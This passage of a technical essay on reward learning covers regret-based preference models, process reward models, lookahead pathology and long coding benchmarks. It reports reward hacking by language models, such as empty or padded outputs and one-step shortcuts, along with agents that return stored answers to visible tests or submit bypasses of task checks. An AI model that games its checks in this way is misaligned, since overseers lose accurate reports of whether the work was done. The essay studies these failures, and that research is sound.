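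The transitions must also stay the same. Suppose someone changes the building so that the detour leads to a room with a reward of 12. An agent that knows each room's reward can work out that the detour is now the better plan, but the old $A^*$ still gives the detour −1.

### What people's comparisons measure

Exact advantages are rare in practice, but approximate ones may be common. A designer learning a reward function from people often shows them two short segments of behaviour, asks which is better and fits a score to the answers. What this score represents depends on how people compare the segments.

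Knox and colleagues consider two models. In the standard *partial return* model, people compare the rewards within the segments. The probability that someone prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to segment $\sigma_2$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Bigl(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Bigr),$$

where the logistic function turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near 1. In the *regret* model, people compare how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour. The formula is the same, with $A^*$ in place of $r$.

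Suppose an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. It loses 2 in both, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The first segment's regret is 0, while the second's is 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts a preference for the first segment, which seems much more realistic. Knox and colleagues also cite their 2022 work, in which the regret model fitted a set of real human preferences better.

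Both models sum a function over the steps of each segment, and the usual algorithm fits that function the same way whichever model is true of people. If people judge by regret, the algorithm learns an approximation of $A^*$. A designer who assumes they judge by partial return then mistakes this approximation for a reward and trains an agent to maximise its sum. If the approximation were exact, this mistake would do no harm. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the standard method works so well even though its model of people is poor.

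The mistake can speed up learning. In 100 *gridworlds*, small simulated tasks in which an agent moves between cells, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantage than when trained on the true reward. But this training was unnecessary, since the agent could have picked the action with the highest learned score.

### Errors and episode endings

The learned score has a weakness when episodes differ in length. The two segments in a comparison are equally long, so adding a constant to the score of every step changes both sums by the same amount, and the data can't determine the constant. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the action with the highest score in each state, but an agent that adds up the scores has a reason to prolong the episode if the constant is positive and to end it if the constant is negative.

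One remedy is to let segments continue past the end of an episode, with extra steps whose reward is defined as 0. This ties the scores to a fixed zero. When Knox and colleagues tried it in 30 random gridworlds, the highest learned score in each state moved closer to 0, where the highest true advantage always is, and agents that added up the scores did much better. They also tested 90 small gridworlds in which they subtracted the highest score in each state from every score in that state. Adding up the scores then worked exactly as well as picking the highest one. They advise against this subtraction in practice because it can change the optimal policies if people judge by partial return.

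Without an exact correction, loops can determine whether the best plan under the learned score ever ends. If some path back to the same state has a positive total, an agent without discounting can repeat it forever, so the best plan never ends. If every loop has a negative total, the best plan always ends. Knox and colleagues predicted that adding up the scores would do better than picking the highest one when this bias toward continuing or ending matched the task, and worse when it didn't. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

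These experiments used very small tasks and preferences simulated from the regret model. They show what follows if people judge by regret, but they don't test whether people do.

### From single replies to conversations

The same ambiguity affects language models. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT have trained a score on human comparisons of replies and chosen each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the score measures a reply's immediate reward, choosing this way ignores how the reply affects the rest of the conversation, but if it measures the optimal advantage, picking the highest-scoring reply is correct even in a long conversation. Knox and colleagues prefer the second interpretation because it doesn't require the unexplained assumption that the discount factor is 0.

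Whether a rating already counts the future depends on what the rater takes into account. A rater who prefers a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer later is giving something like an advantage, while one who judges only how helpful the response is now is not. Knox and colleagues ran no experiments on this with language models. Training on an overseer's approval also depends on the overseer having this kind of foresight.

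A mathematical problem also arises if a designer wants to compare whole conversations. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives its method for single replies. The model should earn reward $r$ while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a number $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from it. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

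where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all replies $y$ to prompt $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation because it is a sum over all possible replies. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two replies to the same prompt. If people instead rate single replies, it doesn't cancel and the algorithm has to learn it, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains.

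*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) argues that the derivation works only for a single turn. In a longer interaction, every turn has its own $Z(s)$. Two conversations that start with the same prompt are usually in different states by the second turn, so their $Z(s)$ terms are no longer equal.

They can still cancel in a special case. Over several turns, the action value $Q$ takes the place of $r$ in the formula for the best policy, with the cost of moving away from the reference model included, and $\beta\log Z(s)$ becomes the value $V(s)$. Rearranging gives

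$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is an advantage. Suppose each reply fully determines the next state and there is no discounting. If we add up the advantages over a complete conversation, the values in the middle cancel as in potential shaping. What remains is the total reward minus the value of the opening prompt, which is the same for both conversations.

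Real users are less predictable. $Q(s,a)$ includes the average value of the states that might come next, which can differ by chance from the value of the state that actually follows. These differences don't cancel when the advantages are summed. Two conversations can therefore differ in total reward because one user happened to reply more helpfully, and the sum of advantages omits that difference. A method that treats the sum as the total reward would then fit the wrong quantity.

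### Scoring each step of reasoning

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores the individual steps of a language model's reasoning, such as the lines of a solution to a maths problem. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers use the term for two kinds of model. Some estimate whether a step is correct, and others estimate the chance that a solution beginning with the steps so far will end with the right answer.

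The chance of eventual success is an action value, so adding it up over the steps makes the same error as in the detour example. A ten-step solution with a 90% chance of eventual success at every step would score 9, while a two-step solution that is certain to succeed would score 2.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding the change in the chance of success instead. A separate policy, called the prover, completes the solution from each point, and a step's score is how much it raises the prover's chance of success. A step that makes no progress scores zero, and the scores over a whole solution add up to the final chance minus the initial one. A strong prover can often solve the problem from almost any starting point, so its action value is high even after a trivial step. Rewarding the change avoids giving such steps high scores.

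Later methods for AI agents use similar differences, with varying guarantees. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, scores progress as a change in potential and proves the usual invariance result. But it presents the proof only as a supporting argument, because its potential only approximates the value of a state and training normalises the scores within groups of attempts. The normalisation is the more serious problem, since the invariance result holds for any potential, however inaccurate.

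*Tev* (2026) gives up invariance to reward partial progress on tasks that an agent can't yet finish. Any attempt that passes a task's test still scores higher than any attempt that fails, so the best outcome still gets the highest score. But when outcomes depend on chance, ranking them correctly isn't enough to ensure that the best approach has the highest average score. For example, an approach that always narrowly fails with a score of 0.9 averages more than one that scores 1 on the 80% of attempts that pass and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.8.

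### Sum or minimum

Scores for correctness don't count future rewards, but adding them up still causes trouble because each additional step brings another score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that, with process reward models, this adding up is the main cause of reward hacking, where a language model gets high scores without solving the problems.

They illustrate this with a nine-step solution. In the first three steps the model only thinks about the problem, and in the other six it tries to solve it but makes mistakes. With summed scores, the three thinking steps get positive advantages (2.54, 1.57 and 0.82) and all six solution steps get negative ones. Training therefore makes thinking more likely and solving less likely, until the model stops attempting a solution.

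Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the scores of the steps and step $w$ has the lowest, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Using the lowest step score makes sense because one wrong step can ruin a whole proof, however good the other steps are. Researchers who use process reward models to pick the best of several finished solutions often already use this minimum. In training, Cheng and colleagues approximate it by giving much larger weights to low scores and adding up the weighted scores, so the rest of the algorithm stays the same. In the nine-step example, all the advantages become negative, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty.

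They trained three language models on about 8,000 maths problems. The process reward model had learned from human judgements of individual steps. For comparison, they trained with *verifiable rewards*, which only check whether the final answer is correct, and with a mixture in which a tenth of the problems had such a check. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on five maths benchmarks (MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23).

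| Language model | Before training | Step scores, minimum | Verifiable rewards | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, even in the mixture. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, well below where it started. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and needed only about 30% as many steps as training with verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

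The difference between the sum and the minimum is large. The best result in the table, 53.3%, is less reliable. It is 5 points higher than with verifiable rewards alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The gains from the mixture on the other two language models depend much less on that benchmark. All these figures are for the best version saved during training, so they don't show any later collapse.

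### The hacks that remained

The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on step scores, hacking appeared at training step 270. The language model began to give empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Happy Birthday". The process reward model gave these responses high scores because it reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more will follow. In another case, the language model put its whole solution into one very long step. Cheng and colleagues blame this on an average they used to compare solutions, which penalised those with more steps.

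The final-answer check could also be exploited. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in the mixture, long, repetitive responses began to pass the check as correct, and training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed within five updates, at step 365.

Every way of combining step scores encourages some kind of hacking. For example, suppose a solution has one step that scores 0.9 and a harder one that scores 0.5.

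| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Both steps and an easy one that scores 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Without the hard step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding a solution with extra steps, and so does averaging them if the added steps score above the average. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports an example in which the number of steps kept growing during training, with the average step score making up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution making up the rest. Taking the minimum never rewards padding, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. It can, however, reward leaving out the hard part.

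This suggests that summation isn't the whole problem. A sum of advantages works because no step can score above zero and a best step scores exactly zero. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already tested two ways to limit the sum. One subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, and the other uses differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. Both reduced reward hacking. The main experiments in *Stop Summation* compare the minimum with the ordinary sum, so they don't show whether the minimum is better than a sum with such limits.

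### Later tests

Gadetsky and colleagues used the code from *Stop Summation* with two new process reward models. One learned from human labels of the first wrong step, and the other learned without labels, from a language model's plausibility scores for each possible position of the first mistake. They ran each combination three times, always with the minimum.

With the labelled process reward model, training on step scores alone collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5B model. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't reliably prevent the collapse. With the unlabelled reward model, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training without signs of hacking, but Qwen2.5-7B started hacking after about 100 iterations. It wrote a single reasoning step and stopped, the kind of shortcut the minimum allows.

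So the minimum doesn't give reliable protection, and a lot depends on the process reward model. The faster collapse doesn't clearly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because Gadetsky and colleagues built their process reward models on a different language model and used twice the learning rate when training on step scores alone. They also didn't compare the minimum with the sum, so the evidence that summed scores collapse almost at once still comes from the original experiments. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains process reward models on a similar weakest-step principle, describes their use in reinforcement learning as an open problem because of reward hacking.

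Reward hacking can also occur when nobody adds up the step scores. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a language-model agent to edit film trailers, a task that can take more than 60 turns. Another model scored each turn, and each score affected only that turn's training signal. At first, training on these scores improved the agent's tool use. Later, the scores kept rising while the agent reasoned at excessive length, made redundant tool calls and completed fewer tasks.

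On three of the four kinds of task, the agent ended up worse with a constant weight on the turn scores than with outcome rewards alone. Zhao and colleagues got better results by reducing the weight to zero partway through training. On the longest task, the average result was 0.201 with outcome rewards alone, 0.239 with a constant weight and 0.293 with the decreasing weight. The turn scores were a poor proxy even for a single turn, so taking their minimum instead of their sum would not have solved the problem.

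## Looking further ahead with an imperfect score

An agent can use a score to plan several steps ahead without adding up scores along the way. It can work out what might follow each action, score only the positions where it stops looking, and take the action that leads to the best one. This is called *lookahead*, and chess programs have long used it to choose moves. Each path is scored only once, so nothing is counted twice. But the search picks the highest score from many more positions than a one-step choice does, which causes a different problem.

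### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose option A is worth 1 and the agent knows this. Option B is worth 0, but the agent has only a score for it, equal to its true value plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent scores B directly, B looks better than A whenever the error is above 1, which happens about 16% of the time.

Now suppose the agent looks further ahead and finds that B leads to 16 later positions, any of which it could choose. Each is truly worth 0, and each score has its own independent error. The agent values B at the highest of the 16 scores, since that is the position it would go to. It chooses A only if all 16 errors are below 1, which has probability $0.841^{16} \approx 0.06$. So it wrongly chooses B about 94% of the time.

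| Positions scored under B | Average of the highest score | How often B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 50% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | over 99.9% |

This is the *optimizer's curse*, in which the best-looking of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate, even if each is right on average. It is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and lookahead makes it worse by adding candidates. In the example, a score that was fairly reliable for a single choice becomes almost useless, although the individual scores are no less accurate.

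The result depends on the errors being independent. If all 16 positions shared the same error, their scores would be equal, and B would win 16% of the time again. The result also depends on A having no errors to select from. If A also led to 16 positions, each worth 1 and scored with the same kind of noise, the search would overestimate both options by the same amount on average. B would then win only about 9% of the time, compared with 24% if the agent scored each option once. So lookahead can also make a noisy score more reliable. The danger is greatest when one option has many more chances than the other of receiving a score that is too high.

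One remedy is to trust noisy scores less. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, treat the choice between actions with estimated advantages as a decision under uncertainty. If the error in an estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and the true advantages vary around zero with variance $\tau^2$, they multiply the estimate by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Their method leaves an exact estimate unchanged and shrinks a very noisy one almost to zero. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one. They report better overall performance in several learning algorithms, including one that uses search to play chess and Go on a small board.

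Applying the same factor to the 16 positions, with both variances set to 1, halves every score under B and leaves A at its known value. B then wins only if some error is above 2, which happens about 31% of the time instead of 94%. The correction depends on how well the agent knows its own errors, and the remaining mistakes here come from setting $\tau^2$ too high, since the true values under B don't vary at all.

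### When deeper search plays worse

In a game, the opponent selects among errors as well. The classic method, *minimax*, assumes that the agent picks the highest value on its turn and the opponent the lowest on theirs. In the 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial board-splitting games in which searching deeper with minimax led to worse decisions. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) recounts this work and extends it to a newer kind of search.

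A small example shows how the pathology can arise. An agent must choose between a winning move and a losing one, and the opponent has five replies to each. All five replies to the winning move leave the agent in a won position. Only one reply to the losing move beats the agent, and the other four are mistakes. The agent's score labels each position as either won or lost, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

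If the agent scores the two moves directly and tosses a coin when the labels are the same, it picks the right move 90% of the time. If it looks one move further, it considers a move winning only if all five replies are labelled "won". The winning move passes this test only 59% of the time, because a single wrong label makes it fail. The losing move passes about 7% of the time, so the agent picks the right move only 76% of the time.

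Nau and colleagues proposed a unified explanation of the pathology in 2010, which Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise. They identified three factors, and each has an effect in the example:

- The *branching factor* is the number of moves in each position. With two replies instead of five, the deeper search would be right 86% of the time.
- *Local similarity* is how closely the true values of nearby positions agree. If all five replies to the losing move won for the opponent, the deeper search would be right about 80% of the time.
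- *Granularity* is the number of different values the score can take. Most of the deeper search's mistakes are lost coin tosses after both moves look lost, and a finer score would often break these ties.

Pathology was most pronounced when branching was high and similarity and granularity were low. Nau and colleagues found that it wasn't widespread in real games, although it occurred in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah. Positions in real games tend to resemble their neighbours, whereas the early artificial games assigned a win or loss to each final position independently, which is close to the worst case for lookahead.

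### Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether *Monte Carlo tree search*, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, has the same weakness. It builds its tree one position at a time and records the average result of all the visits that pass through each position. The most common version, called UCT, picks the move from position $s$ to position $s'$ that maximises

$$\bar{Q}(s') + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s')}},$$

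where $\bar{Q}$ is the average result so far and $n$ counts visits. The second term is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, so a larger $c$ means more exploration.

They tested it on artificial games in which every position is truly won or lost. When a player can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the *critical rate*. At a critical rate of 0 no move is wrong, and at 1 every suboptimal move loses the win.

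For a critical rate of 1, they proved that UCT becomes pathological if $c$ is large enough, even if it scores every position perfectly. The large $c$ makes the search spread evenly over the tree. If each position has two moves, the share of won positions is at first 100 percentage points higher after the right move than after the wrong one. This difference halves at each deeper level, to 50 points, then 25. Most positions in an evenly spread tree are at the deepest levels, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal. Averaging causes the failure because most of the positions it includes are ones a player would never choose.

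The theorem requires extreme exploration, with $c$ at least about 330 for a search of 100 positions, even though the true values are only +1 and −1. The experiments are more worrying because the pathology also appeared at much lower values of $c$. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations. They drew UCT's scores from the chess program Stockfish's evaluations of positions that a deep search judges to be won or lost.

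At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse decisions whatever the branching factor, the exploration constant or the source of the scores. At 0.9 this happened mostly with high branching and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax was also vulnerable in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. This happened even with Stockfish's evaluations, which take many different values, so a fine-grained score doesn't reliably prevent it.

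Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had an estimated critical rate above 0.9. That doesn't make chess pathological, because the rate varies from position to position in chess but is constant in the artificial games, and deeper search was a major reason for the chess computer Deep Blue's success. They leave open whether UCT is pathological in any real domain. They advise plotting decision quality against search effort before relying on a longer search, which seems sensible for any agent with an imperfect score.

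### The bound that favours lookahead

A standard result seems to contradict all this. Suppose an agent has an exact model of its environment and a final score that is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the optimal value $V^*$. It looks $h$ steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan, and then repeats the search from the next state. Its expected return is then at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

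below the best possible, so looking further ahead reduces the maximum loss.

The bound follows from two facts about lookahead that Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) use in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. First, working out one step exactly shrinks the largest error in the values by a factor of $\gamma$, because the reward on that step is exact and only the discounted remainder contains an error. Second, looking $h$ steps ahead is the same as looking one step ahead with values that the agent has already improved $h-1$ times. The error in those values is at most $\gamma^{h-1}\varepsilon$, so the agent misjudges each action by at most $\gamma^h\varepsilon$. It can therefore lose up to $2\gamma^h\varepsilon$ on one step by overrating a bad action and underrating the best one. Adding up these losses over all future steps, with discounting, gives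 the bound.

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum loss is 18 for one step of lookahead, about 7 for ten steps and 2.4 for twenty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it falls only from 198 for one step to 164 for twenty.

Both results can be true because the bound limits the worst-case loss, and the actual loss can rise while the bound falls. Suppose the number of positions under option B doubles with each step of lookahead, and the agent discounts their scores by a factor of 0.9 per step. The highest error grows as positions are added, but discounting reduces its effect.

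| Steps ahead | Positions | Average highest error | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.77 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 64 | 2.34 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.25 | 1.13 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.87 | 0.59 |

The overestimate grows for about the first six steps and then shrinks. An agent that can look only six steps ahead would do better to look just one step ahead, but the overestimate poses little risk if the agent can look twenty-five steps ahead.

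The bound also assumes that errors have a maximum. If no error could exceed 0.9, B would never beat A, however many positions the agent scored. Normally distributed errors have no such limit, so a large enough search will eventually include one big enough to make the agent choose wrongly. The pathological games have no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so the bound gives no guarantee for them. They also have no rewards before the end, so looking further replaces one set of guesses with another until the search reaches the end of the game. Finally, the bound assumes exact lookahead, so it doesn't cover a search that averages over moves nobody would make.

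### Half a plan

Even with exact scores, lookahead can mislead an agent that adopts its advice only partly. Many learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps. They compute the value of the current policy $\pi$, find a better policy $\pi'$, and move some fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\pi'.$$

Efroni and colleagues proved that if $\pi'$ comes from looking one step ahead, any $\alpha$ above zero gives a new policy that is at least as good as $\pi$ in every state and better in some state, unless $\pi$ was already optimal. If $\pi'$ comes from looking two or more steps ahead, only a complete switch ($\alpha = 1$) guarantees an improvement in every environment.

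Their counterexample involves a tightrope. At the start, the agent can stay on the ground, which gives no reward, or step onto the rope. On the rope, it can walk confidently and reach a goal, which gives a reward of 1 on every later step, or hesitate and fall, which gives a reward of $-c$ on every later step. The current policy would always hesitate on the rope, so it stays on the ground and its value at the start is 0.

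An agent that looks two steps ahead plans to step onto the rope and then walk confidently, which is optimal. But if the agent moves only halfway towards this plan, it steps onto the rope half the time and then hesitates half the time. With $c = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value at the start is 8.1 for the full plan and about −3.7 for the half-adopted one, which is worse than never stepping onto the rope. The mixture is harmful whenever $c > \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so a large enough penalty makes any partial update harmful.

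Looking only one step ahead avoids this because it assumes the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. Stepping onto the rope looks bad while the agent would probably fall, so the first updates change only what it does on the rope. After two half-updates, it walks confidently on the rope 75% of the time. Being on the rope is now worth 2.25, and the next update starts to move the agent onto it.

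Even when a multi-step score correctly identifies the best plan, the plan's first action can be a bad choice if the agent doesn't carry out the rest. Efroni and colleagues built a safer algorithm to account for this. It moves the policy towards the multi-step action only if taking that action and then following the current policy is at least as good as following the current policy throughout. Otherwise, it moves the policy towards the one-step action. They proved that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy.

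### Language models that choose one step at a time

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents often make the opposite mistake of looking ahead too little. The paper models step-by-step reasoning as picking the action in each state with the highest score on a local measure, such as how plausible the next step looks.

They prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. For any state where the score ranks action $a$ above action $b$, there is an environment in which $a$ leads to no reward and $b$ leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. The agent gets 0 instead of $M$, however large $M$ is. *Beam search*, which keeps the several best-scoring partial plans instead of one, has the same problem. If it keeps $B$ plans, $B + 1$ high-scoring dead ends are enough to push out the good one. An agent that also counts the reward one step after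 each action finds $M$ immediately.

More lookahead doesn't remove the problem if the reward lies beyond its reach. Wang and colleagues construct tasks of $H$ steps in which an agent that counts only the next $k$ rewards misses

$$\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

rewards of the maximum size. In a task of 21 steps, this is ten rewards for $k = 1$ and four for $k = 4$.

These proofs fix the score first, with no conditions on it, and then choose the environment. They therefore don't apply to a score that tracks the optimal action value in the environment at hand, which would rank $b$ higher. Whether a language model's judgement of the next step already accounts for what comes later is an empirical question.

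In the main experiments, an agent answered questions by following links in a graph of facts. Each graph contained a path to the answer, and nothing in it was random. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next link. The strongest, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate up to three steps by default and asks a language model to compare whole paths. It then takes one step and searches again. The table gives the accuracy on three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks. The last column covers first steps where the researchers had included a trap, an action with a high immediate score that leads to a poor region of the graph.

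| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell for the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% |

Beam search was more accurate than picking the best next step but chose the trap action more often, which suggests that a wider search with the same local score doesn't make up for what the score misses. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to start with the correct action, and all failed when forced to start with the trap action. After a first error, the agent that picked the best next step recovered 5.4% of the time, compared with 29.7% for FLARE.

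This is good evidence that a little lookahead helps in these tasks, but weaker evidence for the claim in the title. FLARE looks further ahead than the simpler methods, but it also scores whole paths instead of single steps, which may be easier for a language model. And in a simulated household, where agents complete tasks through a series of commands, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, while a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without an explicit search. Training can apparently build much of the necessary foresight into step-by-step choices. Three steps of lookahead are also too few to tell whether a much deeper search with the same judge would start to exploit the judge's errors.

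### Long programming tasks

Programming agents can search for hours, often using automated tests as their score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such a score differs from real success. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code. The agent sees a description of the program and tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together as the description requires. The *gap* is the share of visible tests that the program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

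In about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source tool OpenCode, nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000. Code size is only a rough measure of how many steps a task takes, and it explained only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

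Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap during the search, which is closer to the question of lookahead. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and used the visible score to judge the results. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps, and the worst gaps often grew too. With a method that always kept the best version so far, the gap had a flatter curve but didn't disappear.

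In one run, the search first found a genuine compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later found and selected a program that only recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. As with the 16 noisy positions, a longer search had more chances to find a candidate whose score was too high. But the error here was systematic, so shrinking all scores in proportion to random noise would not have helped.

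Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, features worked separately but failed in combination. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that handled different kinds of query didn't share the information they needed. The visible tests were adequate for checking each feature but not the whole program, much as a rating can be right about every single choice and still be inadequate for a sequence of them.

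Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program can fail the hidden tests simply because combining features is harder. When they added tests of combinations to the visible set, the gap in the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had lacked the right signal in that task. In the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several other tasks it barely changed. Better tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the right signal, but they don't help one that lacks the ability.

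In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied even longer work. Their 20 tasks, such as rebuilding a large software library in another programming language, would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of agent and language model five times on each task, for 1,300 runs. The average run processed 27.2 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks.

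In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempt to get around the task or its checks, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained such a bypass. None of these submissions earned any reward. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had another agent search for ways to cheat, and the final grading used several kinds of hidden check. The rates are lower bounds, since the audit could find only attempts that left a trace. They also varied widely by model, with GPT-5.5 submitting a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, so long tasks alone don't explain the behaviour.

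*SWE-Marathon* compares longer and shorter runs of the same task, though it doesn't measure how the gap between visible and real success changes with the number of steps. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. The extra work may not have caused the failures, because agents that get stuck use more tokens than agents that finish and stop. In some of the longest runs the agent was no longer searching, and one agent repeated the same command 877 times in a row.

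## When a series of one-step problems solves the long one

An agent can solve some long problems one step at a time, without deep search, if each step maximises the right objective. Operations researchers have studied such problems since at least the 1960s, because a single choice is much easier to compute than a long plan.

### Sobel's three conditions

Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calls the solution of a long problem "myopic" if one can deduce it from the solution of a *static*, or one-step, problem. The static problem may have a different objective from the immediate reward. Sobel gives three main conditions:

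- *Separable reward*: the reward on each step is a term for the state plus a term for the action, $L(s) + K(a)$.
- *State-independent transitions*: the chance of reaching each next state depends on the action but not on the state in which the agent takes it.
- *Repeatability*: the agent can take the best action of the static problem on every step, forever.

The result follows from regrouping the discounted total. With separable rewards, the total is

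$$G = [L(s_0) + K(a_0)] + \gamma[L(s_1) + K(a_1)] + \gamma^2[L(s_2) + K(a_2)] + \dots$$

The first action influences $s_1$, so it makes sense to put $\gamma L(s_1)$ together with $K(a_0)$. Doing the same on every step gives

$$G = L(s_0) + [K(a_0) + \gamma L(s_1)] + \gamma[K(a_1) + \gamma L(s_2)] + \dots$$

The agent doesn't choose $s_0$. Because transitions don't depend on the current state, the average of each bracket depends only on the action in it:

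$$M(a) = K(a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s') \mid a].$$

Each action affects only its own bracket. If the action with the highest $M$ is always available, taking it at every step maximises every bracket and therefore the total.

Without repeatability, the regrouping still works, so $M$ adds up to the right total for every policy, apart from the fixed $L(s_0)$. But choosing the highest available $M$ on each step may no longer be the best plan.

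This is a case of potential shaping with $L$ as the potential, so one can safely add up $M$ over several steps. When all three conditions hold, $M(a)$ minus its highest value equals the optimal advantage $A^*$. Finding $A^*$ normally requires solving the long problem, but here it requires only the rewards and one step of transitions.

### The corrected objective is not the immediate reward

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent has two actions. The first gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state with a penalty of 4. The second gives a reward of 3 and leads to a state with no penalty.

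| Action | Payment now | Next state's cost, discounted | $M$ | Total if repeated forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | 3 | 30 |

The totals assume a start in the costless state. Starting in the costly one lowers both by 4.

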